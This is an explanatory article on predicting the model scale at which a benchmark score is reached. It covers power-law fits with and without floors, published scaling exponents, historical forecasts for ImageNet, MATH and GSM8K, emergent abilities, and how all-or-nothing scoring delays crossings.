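# Predicting the scale at which an AI model reaches a given benchmark score

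## How a power-law fit gives the scale at which a score is reached

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, with a rule for marking the answers, that researchers use to compare AI models. A model's score is usually the share of questions it gets right, so a score of 60% means an error of 40%. Forecasters mostly work with the error because it shrinks toward a limit as models improve, and a simple curve can describe that decline.

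The models in a forecast differ in scale, which can mean parameters, training data or training compute. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a neural network, and their count measures its size. Training data is the material the network learns from, which for a language model is text, counted in tokens (words or pieces of words). Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations in the training run, which for a language model is roughly six times the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens. A forecaster has to state which measure the forecast uses, because the answers differ enormously.

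Researchers also measure language models by their loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct next token, averaged over the tokens of a text. A model that gives the correct token a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69 on that token, and one that gives it 0.9 has a loss of 0.11. Loss can improve smoothly while every graded answer is still wrong, which is one reason the best-known scaling studies fit loss rather than benchmark scores.

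In many experiments, error and loss have both fallen roughly as a power law in scale, meaning that each tenfold increase in scale reduces them by about the same fraction. Researchers can fit such a curve to small models, then solve it for the model size needed to reach a chosen score. They have published estimates of this kind since 2017.

### The crossing formula

Write $s$ for scale, whichever quantity that is. The usual curve is

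$$\text{error}(s) = E + A\,s^{-\alpha}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the exponent, and a larger exponent means error falls faster as scale grows. The constant $A$ sets the height of the curve. $E$ is the floor, the error that no increase in scale removes. On a benchmark, the floor might come from questions with wrong answer keys. For loss, it exists because nobody can predict the next word of a text with certainty.

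Suppose the forecast concerns a target error, $\text{error}^*$ (10%, say, for a threshold of 80% or 90% correct one would put in 20% or 10%). Subtract the floor from both sides, divide by $A$, and raise both sides to the power $-1/\alpha$. The result is the crossing scale:

$$s^* = \left(\frac{A}{\text{error}^* - E}\right)^{1/\alpha}$$

Zhao and Ren (*Foundations of the Scaling Law*, 2026) give the same inversion for loss above the floor and note that halving this excess loss therefore multiplies the required scale by $2^{1/\alpha}$.

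Many forecasters leave the floor out and measure from the largest model tested, whose scale is $s_0$ and whose error is $\text{error}_0$. If the curve passes through that model, $A$ cancels:

$$\frac{s^*}{s_0} = \left(\frac{\text{error}_0}{\text{error}^*}\right)^{1/\alpha}$$

This version needs only two errors and an exponent, so one can work it out by hand. It assumes that each question has a single answer, which is either right or wrong. A rule that gives credit only if every part of a longer answer is right changes the shape of the curve and the scale at which it reaches the target score.

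### How much depends on the exponent

The exponent $\alpha$ appears in the formula for scale as the power $1/\alpha$, so small differences in $\alpha$ become large differences in scale. The multiples below are calculated from the formula without a floor, not measured.

| Exponent α | Scale needed to halve the error | Scale needed to go from 40% to 10% error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 4 times | 16 times |
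| 0.35 | about 7 times | about 52 times |
| 0.30 | about 10 times | about 102 times |
| 0.25 | 16 times | 256 times |
| 0.10 | about 1,000 times | about a million times |
| 0.05 | about a million times | about a trillion times |

A researcher with a handful of small models could easily be unsure whether the exponent is 0.25 or 0.35, the values in the middle rows of the table. The forecast scale is 256 times that of the largest model tested if the exponent is 0.25, and 52 times if it is 0.35. If scale is measured in compute, that range extends from a large project to one that nobody can afford.

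The uncertainty also grows with the distance of the forecast. Taking logarithms of the formula without a floor gives $\log(s^*/s_0) = \log(\text{error}_0/\text{error}^*)/\alpha$, so an exponent that is 10% too high makes the logarithm of the multiple $s^*/s_0$ about 10% too small. This hardly matters if the forecast multiple is ten, since the true multiple is then about 13, but if the forecast is a million, the true multiple is about 4 million. Zhao and Ren illustrate this on synthetic runs, where the band around the forecast loss widens with distance from the fitted points even though they hold the floor fixed and assume that the power law is true.

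Most published fits do not show an uncertainty band. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) notes that most methods for fitting scaling curves produce a single best estimate, although the extrapolations are inherently uncertain. A crossing scale quoted as one number is therefore suspect, especially when the exponent is small.

### Adding a floor

If the exponent stays at 0.30 but 5% of the questions can never be answered correctly, the error that scale can remove has to fall from 35% to 5%, a factor of seven instead of four. The scale needed to reach the target score then rises from 102 times $s_0$ to about 656 times.

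That comparison is not quite fair, though, because nobody learns the exponent separately from the floor. Both come out of the same data points. Take a fit with $\alpha = 0.30$ and no floor which passes through 40% error at $s_0$. It also passes through about 80% at a tenth of that scale. If the floor is really 5%, the same two points describe a removable error falling from 75% to 35%, and that takes an exponent of about 0.33. With the new exponent the crossing comes at about 365 times $s_0$. So the floor still delays the crossing by a factor of three and a half, but the naive correction overshot. *One has to estimate the floor and the exponent together.*

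The delay grows without limit as the floor approaches the target. With a floor of 9% and the exponent refitted to the same two points, the curve reaches 10% error at about 14,000 times $s_0$, and with a floor of 10% it never does. The two points cannot determine the floor, because a curve can be fitted through both of them for each of these values. Estimating the floor requires models with errors close to it, which the forecaster has not trained.

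*Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) shows the same trade-off in real loss data. It reports several fits to the same set of training runs, each with a different upper limit on the floor. The fitted exponent for compute was 0.048 when the limit held the floor near zero, 0.055 with a fitted floor of 0.37, and 0.074 with a floor of about 1.05.

A pure power law is a straight line with slope $-\alpha$ on a graph with logarithmic axes, but *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) points out that fitting a power law is in general not the same as fitting such a line. If the loss has a floor, the line bends, and its slope at any point is $-\alpha$ multiplied by the share of the loss that lies above the floor. A forecaster who reads the slope where the floor makes up a third of the loss will get an exponent a third too small.

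### Two sets of published exponents

The most cited exponents come from two studies of language models. The studies measured different constants, though people often quote the exponents as rival measurements of the same one.

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters on WebText2, a collection of web pages. They fitted pure power laws to the loss, with no floor. The exponent was 0.076 for parameters, 0.095 for tokens of data and 0.050 for compute. Each exponent holds only while the other resources are plentiful, and the compute exponent also assumes a model of the best size for the budget, trained in small batches. With a fixed batch size, the compute exponent was 0.057. This small difference lowers the predicted increase in compute needed to halve the loss from about a million times to about 190,000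 times.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and fitted parameters $N$ and tokens $D$ together with a floor:

$$L(N, D) = 1.69 + \frac{406.4}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{D^{0.28}}$$

"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" interprets the 1.69 as the entropy of natural text, the loss that would remain for a perfect predictor. The second term is the loss added by the model's finite size, and the third is the loss added by finite training. If a developer always divides compute optimally between parameters and tokens, the two exponents combine to give an exponent for compute of $0.34 \times 0.28 / (0.34 + 0.28)$, about 0.154.

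| Exponent | Source | Scale | Floor | Scale multiple that halves the loss above the floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.076 | Kaplan and colleagues | parameters, without embeddings | none | about 9,100 |
| 0.095 | Kaplan and colleagues | tokens | none | about 1,500 |
| 0.050 | Kaplan and colleagues | compute | none | about 1,000,000 |
| 0.34 | Hoffmann and colleagues | all parameters | 1.69 | about 8 (parameter term only) |
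| 0.28 | Hoffmann and colleagues | tokens | 1.69 | about 12 (data term only) |
| 0.154 | from the fit of Hoffmann and colleagues | compute | 1.69 | about 90 |

Some of the gap comes from how scale is counted. Kaplan and colleagues left out the embedding parameters, which translate tokens into numbers and back, because the trend was cleaner without them. Hoffmann and colleagues included them, which changes the slope because embeddings make up a large share of a small model's parameters. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* counted the compute of its own runs both ways and, fitting a floor each time, got 0.065 without embeddings and 0.074 with them.

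Most of the gap between the two exponents arises because 0.154 applies only to the loss above the floor of 1.69, while 0.050 applies to the whole loss. By the slope rule above, a curve with exponent 0.154 and a floor of 1.69 has an apparent slope of 0.05 where the loss is about 2.5. Fitting a pure power law to the data of Hoffmann and colleagues also gives about 0.05, according to the survey of published exponents in the same 2026 study. Almost every fit without a floor in that survey gives a similar exponent.

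The power laws with and without a floor are compatible within the range of the data, but they diverge when used to calculate the scale needed for a much lower loss. Hoffmann and colleagues tested their fit by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, for which the formula gives a loss of about 1.94. Halving that loss would take a million times the compute under the law without a floor, but would be impossible at any scale under the fit with one, because half of 1.94 is well below the floor of 1.69.

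The formula also shows why a crossing point calculated from parameters alone can mislead: limited data sets a second floor on the loss. With 300 billion tokens of data, which was common for large models before 2022, the loss never drops below about 1.94, however many parameters the model has. Chinchilla reaches roughly the same loss with 70 billion parameters and more text.

Both sets of exponents describe loss on general text and don't directly predict benchmark scores. Kaplan and colleagues left open whether better loss would bring better performance on language tasks, and warned that smooth gains in loss may hide what look like qualitative changes in ability. Using their exponent of 0.050 for benchmark error would imply that cutting the error from 40% to 10% takes a trillion times the compute. The exponent for a benchmark has to come from scores on that benchmark, or from a second curve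 that converts loss into score.

### When to trust the curve beyond its data

A power law cannot hold at every scale. The example fit with $\alpha = 0.30$ and 40% error at $s_0$ implies an error of about 160% at a hundredth of that scale, which is impossible. Very small models score about as well as guessing, the error of very large ones approaches the floor, and the power law describes models in between. Zhao and Ren therefore treat an exponent as a description of one family of models over the fitted range. Changing the data or the training method can change both the slope and the floor.

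Within that range, the evidence for power laws is decent. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* compared them with exponential curves that also level off at a floor, and as the data grew, the power law's mean squared error was 50 to 100 times smaller. But an exponential is a weak alternative, and the same paper raises the question of how far such fits can support predictions several orders of magnitude beyond the data. A curve that looks like a power law over the tested range but slowly changes slope is harder to rule out.

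Hoffmann and colleagues saw such a change in their own runs. The curve of lowest loss for each amount of compute bent slightly, and straight lines fitted to its first, middle and last thirds extrapolated to different values. They left the bend out of their model. This can make extrapolations unreliable, as their projections of the compute needed to train a model of a given size optimally show. Two of their fitting methods differ by a factor of 1.2 for a model of 400 million parameters, but by a factor of almost five for one of 10 trillion parameters, which is hundreds of times larger than any model in the fit.

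More recent work has found bends in scaling curves that a single exponent cannot fit. *Zero-Shot Performance Prediction for Probabilistic Scaling Laws* (2025) notes that the slope of loss against compute depends on the range of compute examined. In *Fault-tolerant foundation models* (2026), the form of Hoffmann and colleagues failed badly whenever the experimental variable $p$ was above zero. The errors followed a clear curve as parameters increased, and the fit needed an extra curvature term.

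Fitted curves that differ by little more than 1% near the top of the tested range can give answers that differ tenfold for the compute needed to reach a lower loss. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* reports a single power law that explained 99.7% of the variance but missed systematically at both ends of the range. A sum of two power laws fitted much better, with a steep term (exponent about 0.21) that fades and a gradual term (about 0.03) that takes over. At 200 petaflop-hours, near the top of the tested range, the paper's fitted curves give losses of 2.49 with almost no floor, 2.51 with a high floor and 2.52 with two exponents (a petaflop-hour is $3.6 \times 10^{18}$ operations). Solving the same curves for a loss of 2.0 gives roughly 20,000, 60,000 and 200,000 petaflop-hours, respectively.

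A good fit inside the range is thus weak evidence that the curve will hold beyond it. A better test is to hide the largest models, fit the curve to the rest and check whether it predicts the hidden models' scores. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends this, along with checking the residuals, the gaps between curve and data. If they scatter at random, the form may be right. If the data run above the curve at one end and below it at the other, the slope is changing and the predicted crossing will be wrong in a predictable direction. A forecaster whose curve passes both checks, for one family of models trained and scored in the same way, has reason to trust it about as far beyond the data as the hidden models were beyond the fitted ones. I would not trust it much further, since passing a test at ten times the fitted scale does not justify a forecast at a thousand times.

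The fitted curve can also include the bends. In *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022) smoothly joined several power laws, each with its own slope. They compared this form with four simpler ones on held-out larger scales. It extrapolated best on 69% of the image-classification tasks and 75% of the language tasks, compared with 4% and 5% for the ordinary power law with a floor. A successor, *Unified Neural Scaling Laws* (Caballero, Jaini and colleagues, 2026), lets parameters, data and training steps vary at once and adds limits for chance-level performance. It also reports better extrapolation than earlier forms.

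However, the points used for fitting in the 2022 comparisons usually included the region around a break. For a small network learning to add four-digit numbers, the slope steepened at a training set of about 415 examples, and Caballero and colleagues could extrapolate accurately only when they had some runs with at least 720. A forecaster with runs only up to 400 examples would have seen no sign of the steeper slope and would have greatly overestimated the number of examples needed to reach the target score.

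## 2017 to 2022: the first forecasts and what became of them

The earliest of these forecasts came from Baidu, the Chinese search company. In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017) trained networks to translate, predict text, classify images and transcribe speech. In each field, they took subsets of a large training set, each about twice the size of the one before. For each subset, they looked for the network size that gave the lowest error. This error fell as a power law in the amount of training data in all four fields.

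Theory had mostly predicted exponents of 0.5 or 1. Measured exponents were between about 0.07 and 0.35, so improvement would require far more data than theorists had thought. But the exponents were stable. Two quite different designs of word-prediction network both gave 0.066, to within 1%. A different training algorithm for a character-prediction network lowered its error by about 5% and left the slope nearly unchanged. If a better design only shifts the curve, a forecaster can extrapolate the current slope without having to predict future network designs.

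The scoring rule changed the exponent even for the same networks. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the exponent was 0.309 when only the network's first guess counted and 0.488 when any of its top five guesses could be right. Halving the error therefore takes about nine times as many images under the first rule and about four times as many under the second.

### Solving the curves for a target

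Two years later, Hestness, Ardalani and Diamos (2019) used the curves to make forecasts in *Beyond Human-Level Accuracy*. They collected target accuracies from experts and earlier studies, then used each curve to calculate how much data would be needed to reach the target. They calculated the model size from a second power law, which relates the amount of data to the best network size. They projected that data would have to grow 33- to 971-fold and models 6.6- to 456-fold.

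In the image row, for example, the best error at the time was 19.4% and the target was 5%, a ratio of 3.88. Raising 3.88 to the power 1/0.309 gives the required increase in data, about 81 times, which would take the training set from 1.3 million images to roughly 100 million. The best network size grew as the amount of data to the power 0.57, so the network would have to be about 12 times larger (81^0.57).

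| Task | Error or loss then | Target | Exponent | Data multiple, as published | Data multiple from the formula | Model multiple, as published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting words | 3.37 nats | 2.48 nats | 0.066 | 100 | 104 | 23 |
| Predicting characters | 1.30 bits | 0.70 bits | 0.092 | 971 | 836 | 456 |
| Translation | 28% | 12% | 0.128 | 750 | 750 | 90 |
| Speech recognition | 9.5% | 4% | 0.291 | 33 | 20 | 6.6 |
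| Image classification | 19.4% | 5% | 0.309 | 81 | 81 | 12 |

Four of the five rows agree with the formula, counting the character row, which differs only because of rounding (an exponent of 0.090 gives 970). The exception is the speech row, where the printed exponent and errors give about 20 times the data. Getting 33 times would require an exponent near 0.25.

A worse problem is that the estimates in the two language rows, 100 and 971, are probably far too low. Hestness and colleagues chose targets close to the estimated entropy of English, which is the floor for the loss, but extrapolated with a power law that has no floor.

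The forecast for predicting words was 77 billion words of training data and 23.8 billion parameters, and a single pass through that data would have taken about 84 years on one processor. Developers soon trained language models of that size anyway. GPT-3, which OpenAI published in 2020, has 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, or somewhat more than 200 billion words. Its loss can't be used to check the forecast, because the Baidu curve is for a different collection of text and a vocabulary of only 10,000 words.

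The curves also gave no way to predict the error of a particular model, as *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales* (2019) points out. They established a power law between error and the amount of data, but someone who lacked the resources to search for the best network at each size could not use them.

### Reading the slope from published results

In *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*, Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues (2020) forecast the compute needed to reach lower error rates without training any models themselves. They reviewed 1,058 papers, recorded each model's error and compute where the papers reported them, and fitted curves to the data.

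For ImageNet, the compute needed grew as roughly the ninth power of the improvement in error (95% interval 7 to 13.9), so the improvement grew as roughly the 0.11 power of compute. This fit counted compute as the operations in one pass through the network. Another fit used training compute, estimated from the hardware and running time, and gave roughly the fourteenth power.

The best error in their data was 11.5%, or 2.3 times their target of 5%. Under the fourteenth-power relationship, reaching that target would take 2.3 to the fourteenth power, or a little over 100,000, times as much compute. They estimated that such a training run would cost about $100 billion. They also fitted a curve in which compute grows exponentially as the error falls. It described the data about as well, but it implied that reaching 5% would take 10 trillion times the compute of the best existing model. For an error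 of 1%, the two curves give compute estimates that differ by 92 orders of magnitude.

Thompson and colleagues did not expect anyone to train these models. They used the numbers to argue that progress along the existing trend would become unaffordable and that methods would have to change. A time trend in their regression suggested that three years of better algorithms were worth about as much as a tenfold increase in compute. At that rate, algorithms would supply the missing factor of 100,000 in 15 years, although Thompson and colleagues warned that the gain might not apply to the best models.

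The Baidu forecast and this one can be compared directly because both target 5% error on ImageNet. Training compute grows with data multiplied by model size, so going from 19.4% to 5% error takes about 1,000 times the compute on the Baidu curves (81 × 12). On the fourteenth-power law, it takes about 180 million times the compute. The most likely reason for the gap is that the two fits describe different things. The Baidu group increased data and model size together and tuned the network at every step. Published models differ in design, age and training method as well as in compute, and compute explained only 43% of the variance in error in the ninth-power fit. A slope fitted to such a collection describes the results other people happened to get from their compute, so it is a poor guide to what a well-planned increase in scale would achieve.

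### Straight lines and S-curves

OpenAI tested eight GPT-3 models of different sizes on the same tasks, which made it possible to extrapolate many benchmark scores at once. In *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, Finnveden (2020) sorted the benchmarks into 11 categories and rescaled each score so that 0 was the score expected from guessing and 1 was his estimate of the best possible score.

He plotted the scores against each model's loss on general text rather than against model size, because all eight models had trained on 300 billion tokens. That was more than was efficient for the small models, so they scored higher than a small training budget would normally allow. He then used the scaling laws of Kaplan and colleagues to calculate how much compute a lower loss would require. This method assumes that two models with the same loss do equally well on the benchmarks, however they reached that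 loss.

Finnveden then fitted both straight lines and logistic curves. A score that runs from 0 to 1 ought to follow some kind of S-curve, rising slowly at first, then fast, then slowly again near the top, but noisy data from the lower part of an S-curve do not show where it will bend. A logistic curve is an S-curve that becomes a straight line when plotted in log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. He thought that the straight lines would reach scores above 90% too early and that the logistic curves were more likely to be too pessimistic than too optimistic.

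The choice between a line and a logistic curve can change the forecast substantially. Suppose the two agree at a score of 50%, in both height and slope. To reach 95%, the logistic curve needs 1.6 times as many tenfold increases in scale as the line, so if the line needs three, the logistic curve needs almost five. Finnveden's estimates were in this range. He thought near-perfect scores would require at least three orders of magnitude more compute than GPT-3, and that five or six would more likely than not be enough, at a cost of $100 billion to $1 trillion at 2020 prices. Better software and cheaper hardware might reduce that to between $1 billion and $10 billion within a decade.

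Three categories did not fit a straight line, so he drew none for them. Scores on arithmetic and on unscrambling words stayed flat for most of the range and then rose quickly, and scores on a set of questions written to fool language models had barely begun to rise. He suspected that arithmetic and unscrambling were narrow tasks that become easy once a model learns a trick.

The first check came in April 2022 with PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters (Narang and Chowdhery, 2022, *Pathways Language Model (PaLM)*). *PaLM in "Extrapolating GPT-N performance"* (Finnveden, 2022) added PaLM's scores to the old graph without refitting the curves. The average score was right on the trend. Scores on common-sense reasoning and reading comprehension were also on their curves, while scores on question answering, sentence completion and pronoun resolution were below theirs. The score on SuperGLUE,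 a mixed suite of language tasks, was above its curve.

This was a good result, but it tested only a small part of the forecast's range. PaLM used about eight times the compute of GPT-3, which is less than one order of magnitude, and the forecast covered five or six. Finnveden also pointed out that his weighting of the benchmarks was arbitrary, and that a model that only matched the old trend after two years of better methods was arguably behind it. In 2023, GPT-4 allowed a test over a wider range, at an estimated 65 times GPT-3's compute, but OpenAI had published its scores on only four of the benchmarks. Finnveden found that GPT-4 was ahead of the trend on school science questions, behind it on two of the other benchmarks, and again close to it on average.

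### The MATH forecast

The least accurate forecast was about mathematics. In *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021) collected 12,500 problems from high-school competitions. A program marks only the final answer, as right or wrong. The best model they tested scored 6.9%, while a computer science PhD student who didn't especially like mathematics got 40% on a sample of 20 problems. The researchers estimated that a language model would need about $10^{35}$ parameters to reach 40% if accuracy kept rising linearly with the logarithm of model size.

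One can reproduce that number from two of their results. GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, scored 5.4% with 0.1 billion parameters and 6.9% with 1.5 billion. The 15-fold increase in parameters, or 1.18 tenfold increases, added 1.5 percentage points, which is 1.28 points per tenfold increase. At that rate, gaining the remaining 33.1 points to reach 40% would take about 26 more tenfold increases, and $1.5 \times 10^9$ multiplied by $10^{26}$ is about $10^{35}$.

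Other curves fit the same two scores as well as a straight line does, and the table shows three of them. The power law in error is the formula from the previous section without a floor. The power law in −log(score) treats the whole answer as one token, so −log(score) is the loss on that token.

| Curve through 5.4% and 6.9% | Accuracy at 0.3B | Accuracy at 0.7B | Parameters for 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
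| Power law in error | 6.01% | 6.48% | about 10^41.5 |
| Straight line in accuracy | 6.01% | 6.48% | about 10^35 |
| Power law in −log(score) | 5.98% | 6.45% | about 10^23.5 |
| Straight line in log-odds | 5.97% | 6.44% | about 10^19 |
| Measured by Hendrycks and colleagues | 6.2% | 6.4% | |

The forecasts span more than 22 orders of magnitude. Each curve has two adjustable constants and so passes exactly through two points, which means goodness of fit cannot be used to choose between them. Scores from the two models in between cannot settle the choice either, because the curves differ there by at most 0.04 percentage points, or two problems in a test set of 5,000. Chance alone moves a score of 6% on a test of that size by about 0.34 points, or 17 problems. Telling the curves apart at these model sizes would require over a million problems.

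The curves differ in how they bend, and over a range of 1.5 points they have hardly begun to bend. A model with a trillion parameters, more than 600 times the largest in the fit, would still score 10.5% on the straight line and 12.2% on the log-odds line. This order is the reverse of that in Finnveden's case, because an S-curve speeds up as it leaves zero, which puts it ahead of a straight line, but slows down above 50% and so reaches a high target later.

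The slope is also uncertain. If the two scores are independent samples, the gap between them is 1.5 points, with a standard error of 0.5. Changing the gap by one standard error in either direction moves the straight-line forecast to about $10^{29}$ or $10^{47}$ parameters. The choice of models matters about as much. GPT-3, shown eight solved problems but not trained on MATH, scored 3.0% with 13 billion parameters and 5.2% with 175 billion. A straight line through those two scores reaches 40% at about $10^{29}$ parameters, a millionth of the number forecast by the line through GPT-2's scores.

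In June 2022 Google's Minerva passed 40% with 540 billion ($10^{11.7}$) parameters. Minerva was PaLM trained further on scientific papers and web pages containing mathematics, and it wrote out its solutions step by step. It scored 50.3% when Google took the most common final answer among many attempts at each problem. With one attempt per problem, as in the original forecast, it scored 33.6%.

So the forecast was too high by about 23 orders of magnitude. If the log-odds line correctly describes the effect of scale alone, 16 of these came from choosing a straight line and the other 7 from better methods and data. If the power law in −log(score) is correct, the two causes contributed almost equally. The data don't show which curve is correct, so the error can't be divided exactly, but even the most favorable curve leaves a factor of more than ten million that size does not explain.

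Hendrycks and colleagues had already found part of that factor. Before training their GPT-2 models on MATH, they trained them on a new 23-gigabyte collection of exercises and worked solutions. This made the 0.1-billion-parameter model about as good as one 130 times larger without that training, which accounts for two of the missing orders of magnitude.

The benefit of written-out reasoning was much harder to foresee, because the method lowered accuracy in the researchers' tests, from 6.9% to 5.3% when the largest GPT-2 wrote a full solution before answering. The researchers guessed that an early mistake spoiled the rest of the solution, and suggested that the method might start to help once models made fewer mistakes. A forecaster who judged the method by its effect on GPT-2 would have wrongly expected it to hurt later models too.

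The forecast was conditional. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote that larger models would not be enough *if the trend continued* and that the field would need new algorithms. A model with $10^{19}$ parameters is as impractical as one with $10^{35}$, so that conclusion holds for every curve in the table. But a reader who took $10^{35}$ literally would have expected decades of work before a model reached 40%, which happened about a year later.

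### The GSM8K forecast

In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021), Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues made a similar forecast for easier questions. Their benchmark, GSM8K, has 8,500 primary and middle school word problems that each take two to eight steps of simple arithmetic. They trained GPT-3 models of several sizes on the problems and extrapolated accuracy as a straight line against the logarithm of model size. By this estimate, which they called naive, a model would need $10^{16}$ parameters to solve 80% of the problems.

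The choice of curve makes much less difference here. The 6-billion-parameter model solved 20.6%. A straight line from there to 80% at $10^{16}$ parameters rises about 9.5 points for each tenfold increase in size and passes through roughly 35% at 175 billion, the largest size tested. A log-odds line through the scores at 6 billion and 175 billion reaches 80% at about $10^{15.4}$ parameters, and a power law in −log(score) through the same points reaches it at about $10^{17}$. These two estimates differ by a factor of 40, whereas the corresponding curves for MATH differed by a factor of $10^{16}$. The gap is smaller because scores of 20% and 35% are well into the steep part of the S-curve and much closer to the target than the MATH scores were.

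The forecast still failed. GPT-4 solved 92% of the problems in March 2023. OpenAI has not published its size, but its estimated training compute of $2 \times 10^{25}$ operations rules out $10^{16}$ parameters. With that much compute, a network of that size that uses all its parameters on every token could have trained on only about 330 million tokens, roughly a thousandth of GPT-3's training data. If GPT-4 trained on at least as much text as GPT-3, it had at most about $10^{13}$ parameters. The most optimistic of the curves above requires more than 200 times as many.

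The curve therefore accounted for almost none of this miss. The forecast already included a calculator and written-out reasoning, which raised the share of problems the 6-billion-parameter model solved from 5.2% to 20.6%. It left out gains from better training data and from more work on each question, and Cobbe and colleagues measured one such gain in the same paper. They trained a second model, the verifier, to estimate whether a solution was correct, had the first model write 100 solutions to each problem, and submitted the one that the verifier rated highest. This improved the results about as much as they would have expected from making the model 30 times larger.

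"Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems" also noted that reaching 80% on GSM8K by making the model larger would be expensive. The effect of adding training problems was even harder to extrapolate, because accuracy did not rise along a straight line, but the paper estimated that the 175-billion-parameter model would probably need at least 100 times as many. By comparison, the forecast based on parameters called for a model about 57,000 times larger than that one.

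### The claim that some crossings cannot be forecast

The forecasts above all start from scores that were already improving, however slowly. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022), written mostly by researchers at Google, collects cases where smaller models' scores showed no trend to extrapolate. It calls an ability emergent if it is absent in smaller models and present in larger ones, and concludes that nobody could predict such an ability simply by extrapolating from the smaller models.

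Many of their examples came from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests contributed by researchers from many institutions. On a test of adding and subtracting three-digit numbers and multiplying two-digit ones, GPT-3 models scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training compute, until the score jumped at $2 \times 10^{22}$ operations and 13 billion parameters. The score of LaMDA, a Google model, made the same jump at $10^{23}$ operations and 68 billion parameters. Scores for unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian showed similar patterns. Finnveden had left arithmetic and unscrambling out of his straight-line fits because of curves like these.

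Such a flat stretch can mislead people about why a model fails. On a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, GPT-3 scored no better than chance when given one example. Its developers suggested that the cause might be its architecture, which processes text in only one direction. PaLM also processes text in one direction, and it still scored at chance with 62 billion parameters but clearly above chance with 540 billion.

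Methods can be emergent in the same sense. Wei and colleagues reported that asking LaMDA to write out its reasoning on math word problems beat asking for the answer directly only in models trained with at least about $10^{23}$ operations. This fits Hendrycks and colleagues' finding that writing out the reasoning harmed GPT-2's performance. It also made the MATH forecast harder, because the forecaster would have had to guess both how the score rises with size under the current method and at what size a method that did not yet work would start working.

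However, the definition doesn't support the conclusion Wei and colleagues drew from it. They defined these abilities as ones that small models lack, and concluded that nobody could have predicted them from small models. But a flat line of scores rules out only the prediction methods that use the score itself. The scale at which an ability appears also varies between models. GPT-3 and LaMDA, for example, differed fivefold in the size at which they became able to do arithmetic. Wei and colleagues acknowledged this variation, and expected better training data to give smaller models some of these abilities.

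Ganguli and colleagues had made a related argument earlier the same year in "Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models". They argued that loss on general text falls smoothly with scale, but performance on particular tasks may not improve as smoothly. Wei and colleagues cited them for the view that nobody can predict performance on such tasks in advance. On this view, a developer may know before training what a model's loss will be, but not what it will be able to do.

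The discussion section of *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* already included one possible explanation for sudden jumps in benchmark scores. If a long answer counts only when every part is right, steady improvement in the parts can look like a jump in the score. Wei and colleagues thought this explanation was incomplete at best, because they also saw jumps on multiple-choice questions, where an answer has only one part. Whether the scoring creates the jumps became the main dispute of the following year.

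They did find that on six BIG-Bench tasks with a sudden jump in scores, the loss on the correct answer was already falling in models that still scored close to guessing. The BIG-Bench researchers had reported the same pattern earlier. Forecasters could therefore measure improvement in models too small to show the jump, but they could not yet use it to predict the scale at which scores would start to rise.

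## 2023: how requiring every part to be right moves the crossing

In 2022, Wei and colleagues concluded that scoring methods do not fully explain sudden jumps in benchmark scores. A year later, three Stanford researchers expressed the scoring explanation as a formula and argued that it accounts for many of the jumps. Forecasters can use the same formula to work out how much larger a model must be to reach a target score when an answer counts only if every part is right.

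A part is any piece of an answer that can be right or wrong by itself, such as a digit, a token or a step of reasoning. All-or-nothing scoring gives credit only if every part is right. Researchers usually call it exact match when it is used for written answers. Partial-credit scoring gives credit in proportion to how many parts are right.

### The cost of requiring every part

Suppose a model gets one part right with probability $p(s) = \exp(-A\,s^{-\alpha})$. Since loss is the negative logarithm of this probability, the assumption is simply that the loss on a part falls as a power law with no floor. If an answer has $L$ parts that are equally hard and independent of each other, the chance of getting them all right is the product of the separate chances:

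$$p(s)^L = \exp(-L\,A\,s^{-\alpha})$$

To find the crossing scale, set this equal to the threshold $\tau$, take logarithms and solve for $s$:

$$s^*_L = \left(\frac{L\,A}{\ln(1/\tau)}\right)^{1/\alpha} = L^{1/\alpha}\, s^*_1$$

All-or-nothing scoring therefore multiplies the crossing scale by $L^{1/\alpha}$. The average fraction of correct parts is still $p(s)$, so a partial-credit score reaches the threshold at the same scale as a single part. The table lists the multiple for several answer lengths.

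| Parts that must all be right | α = 0.5 | α = 0.3 | α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 times | about 10 times | about 1,000 times |
| 5 | 25 times | about 214 times | about 10 million times |
| 10 | 100 times | about 2,150 times | 10 billion times |
| 20 | 400 times | about 22,000 times | about 10 trillion times |

For five parts, an exponent of 0.35 gives a delay of about 99 times and one of 0.25 gives 625 times.

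Allowing one mistake in five parts removes most of the delay. The chance of getting at least four parts right is $5p^4 - 4p^5$, which reaches 50% when each part is right about 69% of the time. To get all five right half the time, each part must be right 87% of the time. At an exponent of 0.3, the score reaches 50% at 214 times the scale a single part needs if all five parts must be right, about 7.6 times if at least four must be, and the same scale if at least three must be.

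The next table shows the same five-part answer as scale grows, with an exponent of 0.3. Scale is set to 1 at the point where a single part is right half the time.

| Scale | Average fraction of parts right | At least four of five right | All five right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/100 | 6% | 0.008% | 0.0001% |
| 1/10 | 25% | 1.6% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 50% | 19% | 3% |
| 10 | 71% | 54% | 18% |
| 100 | 84% | 82% | 42% |
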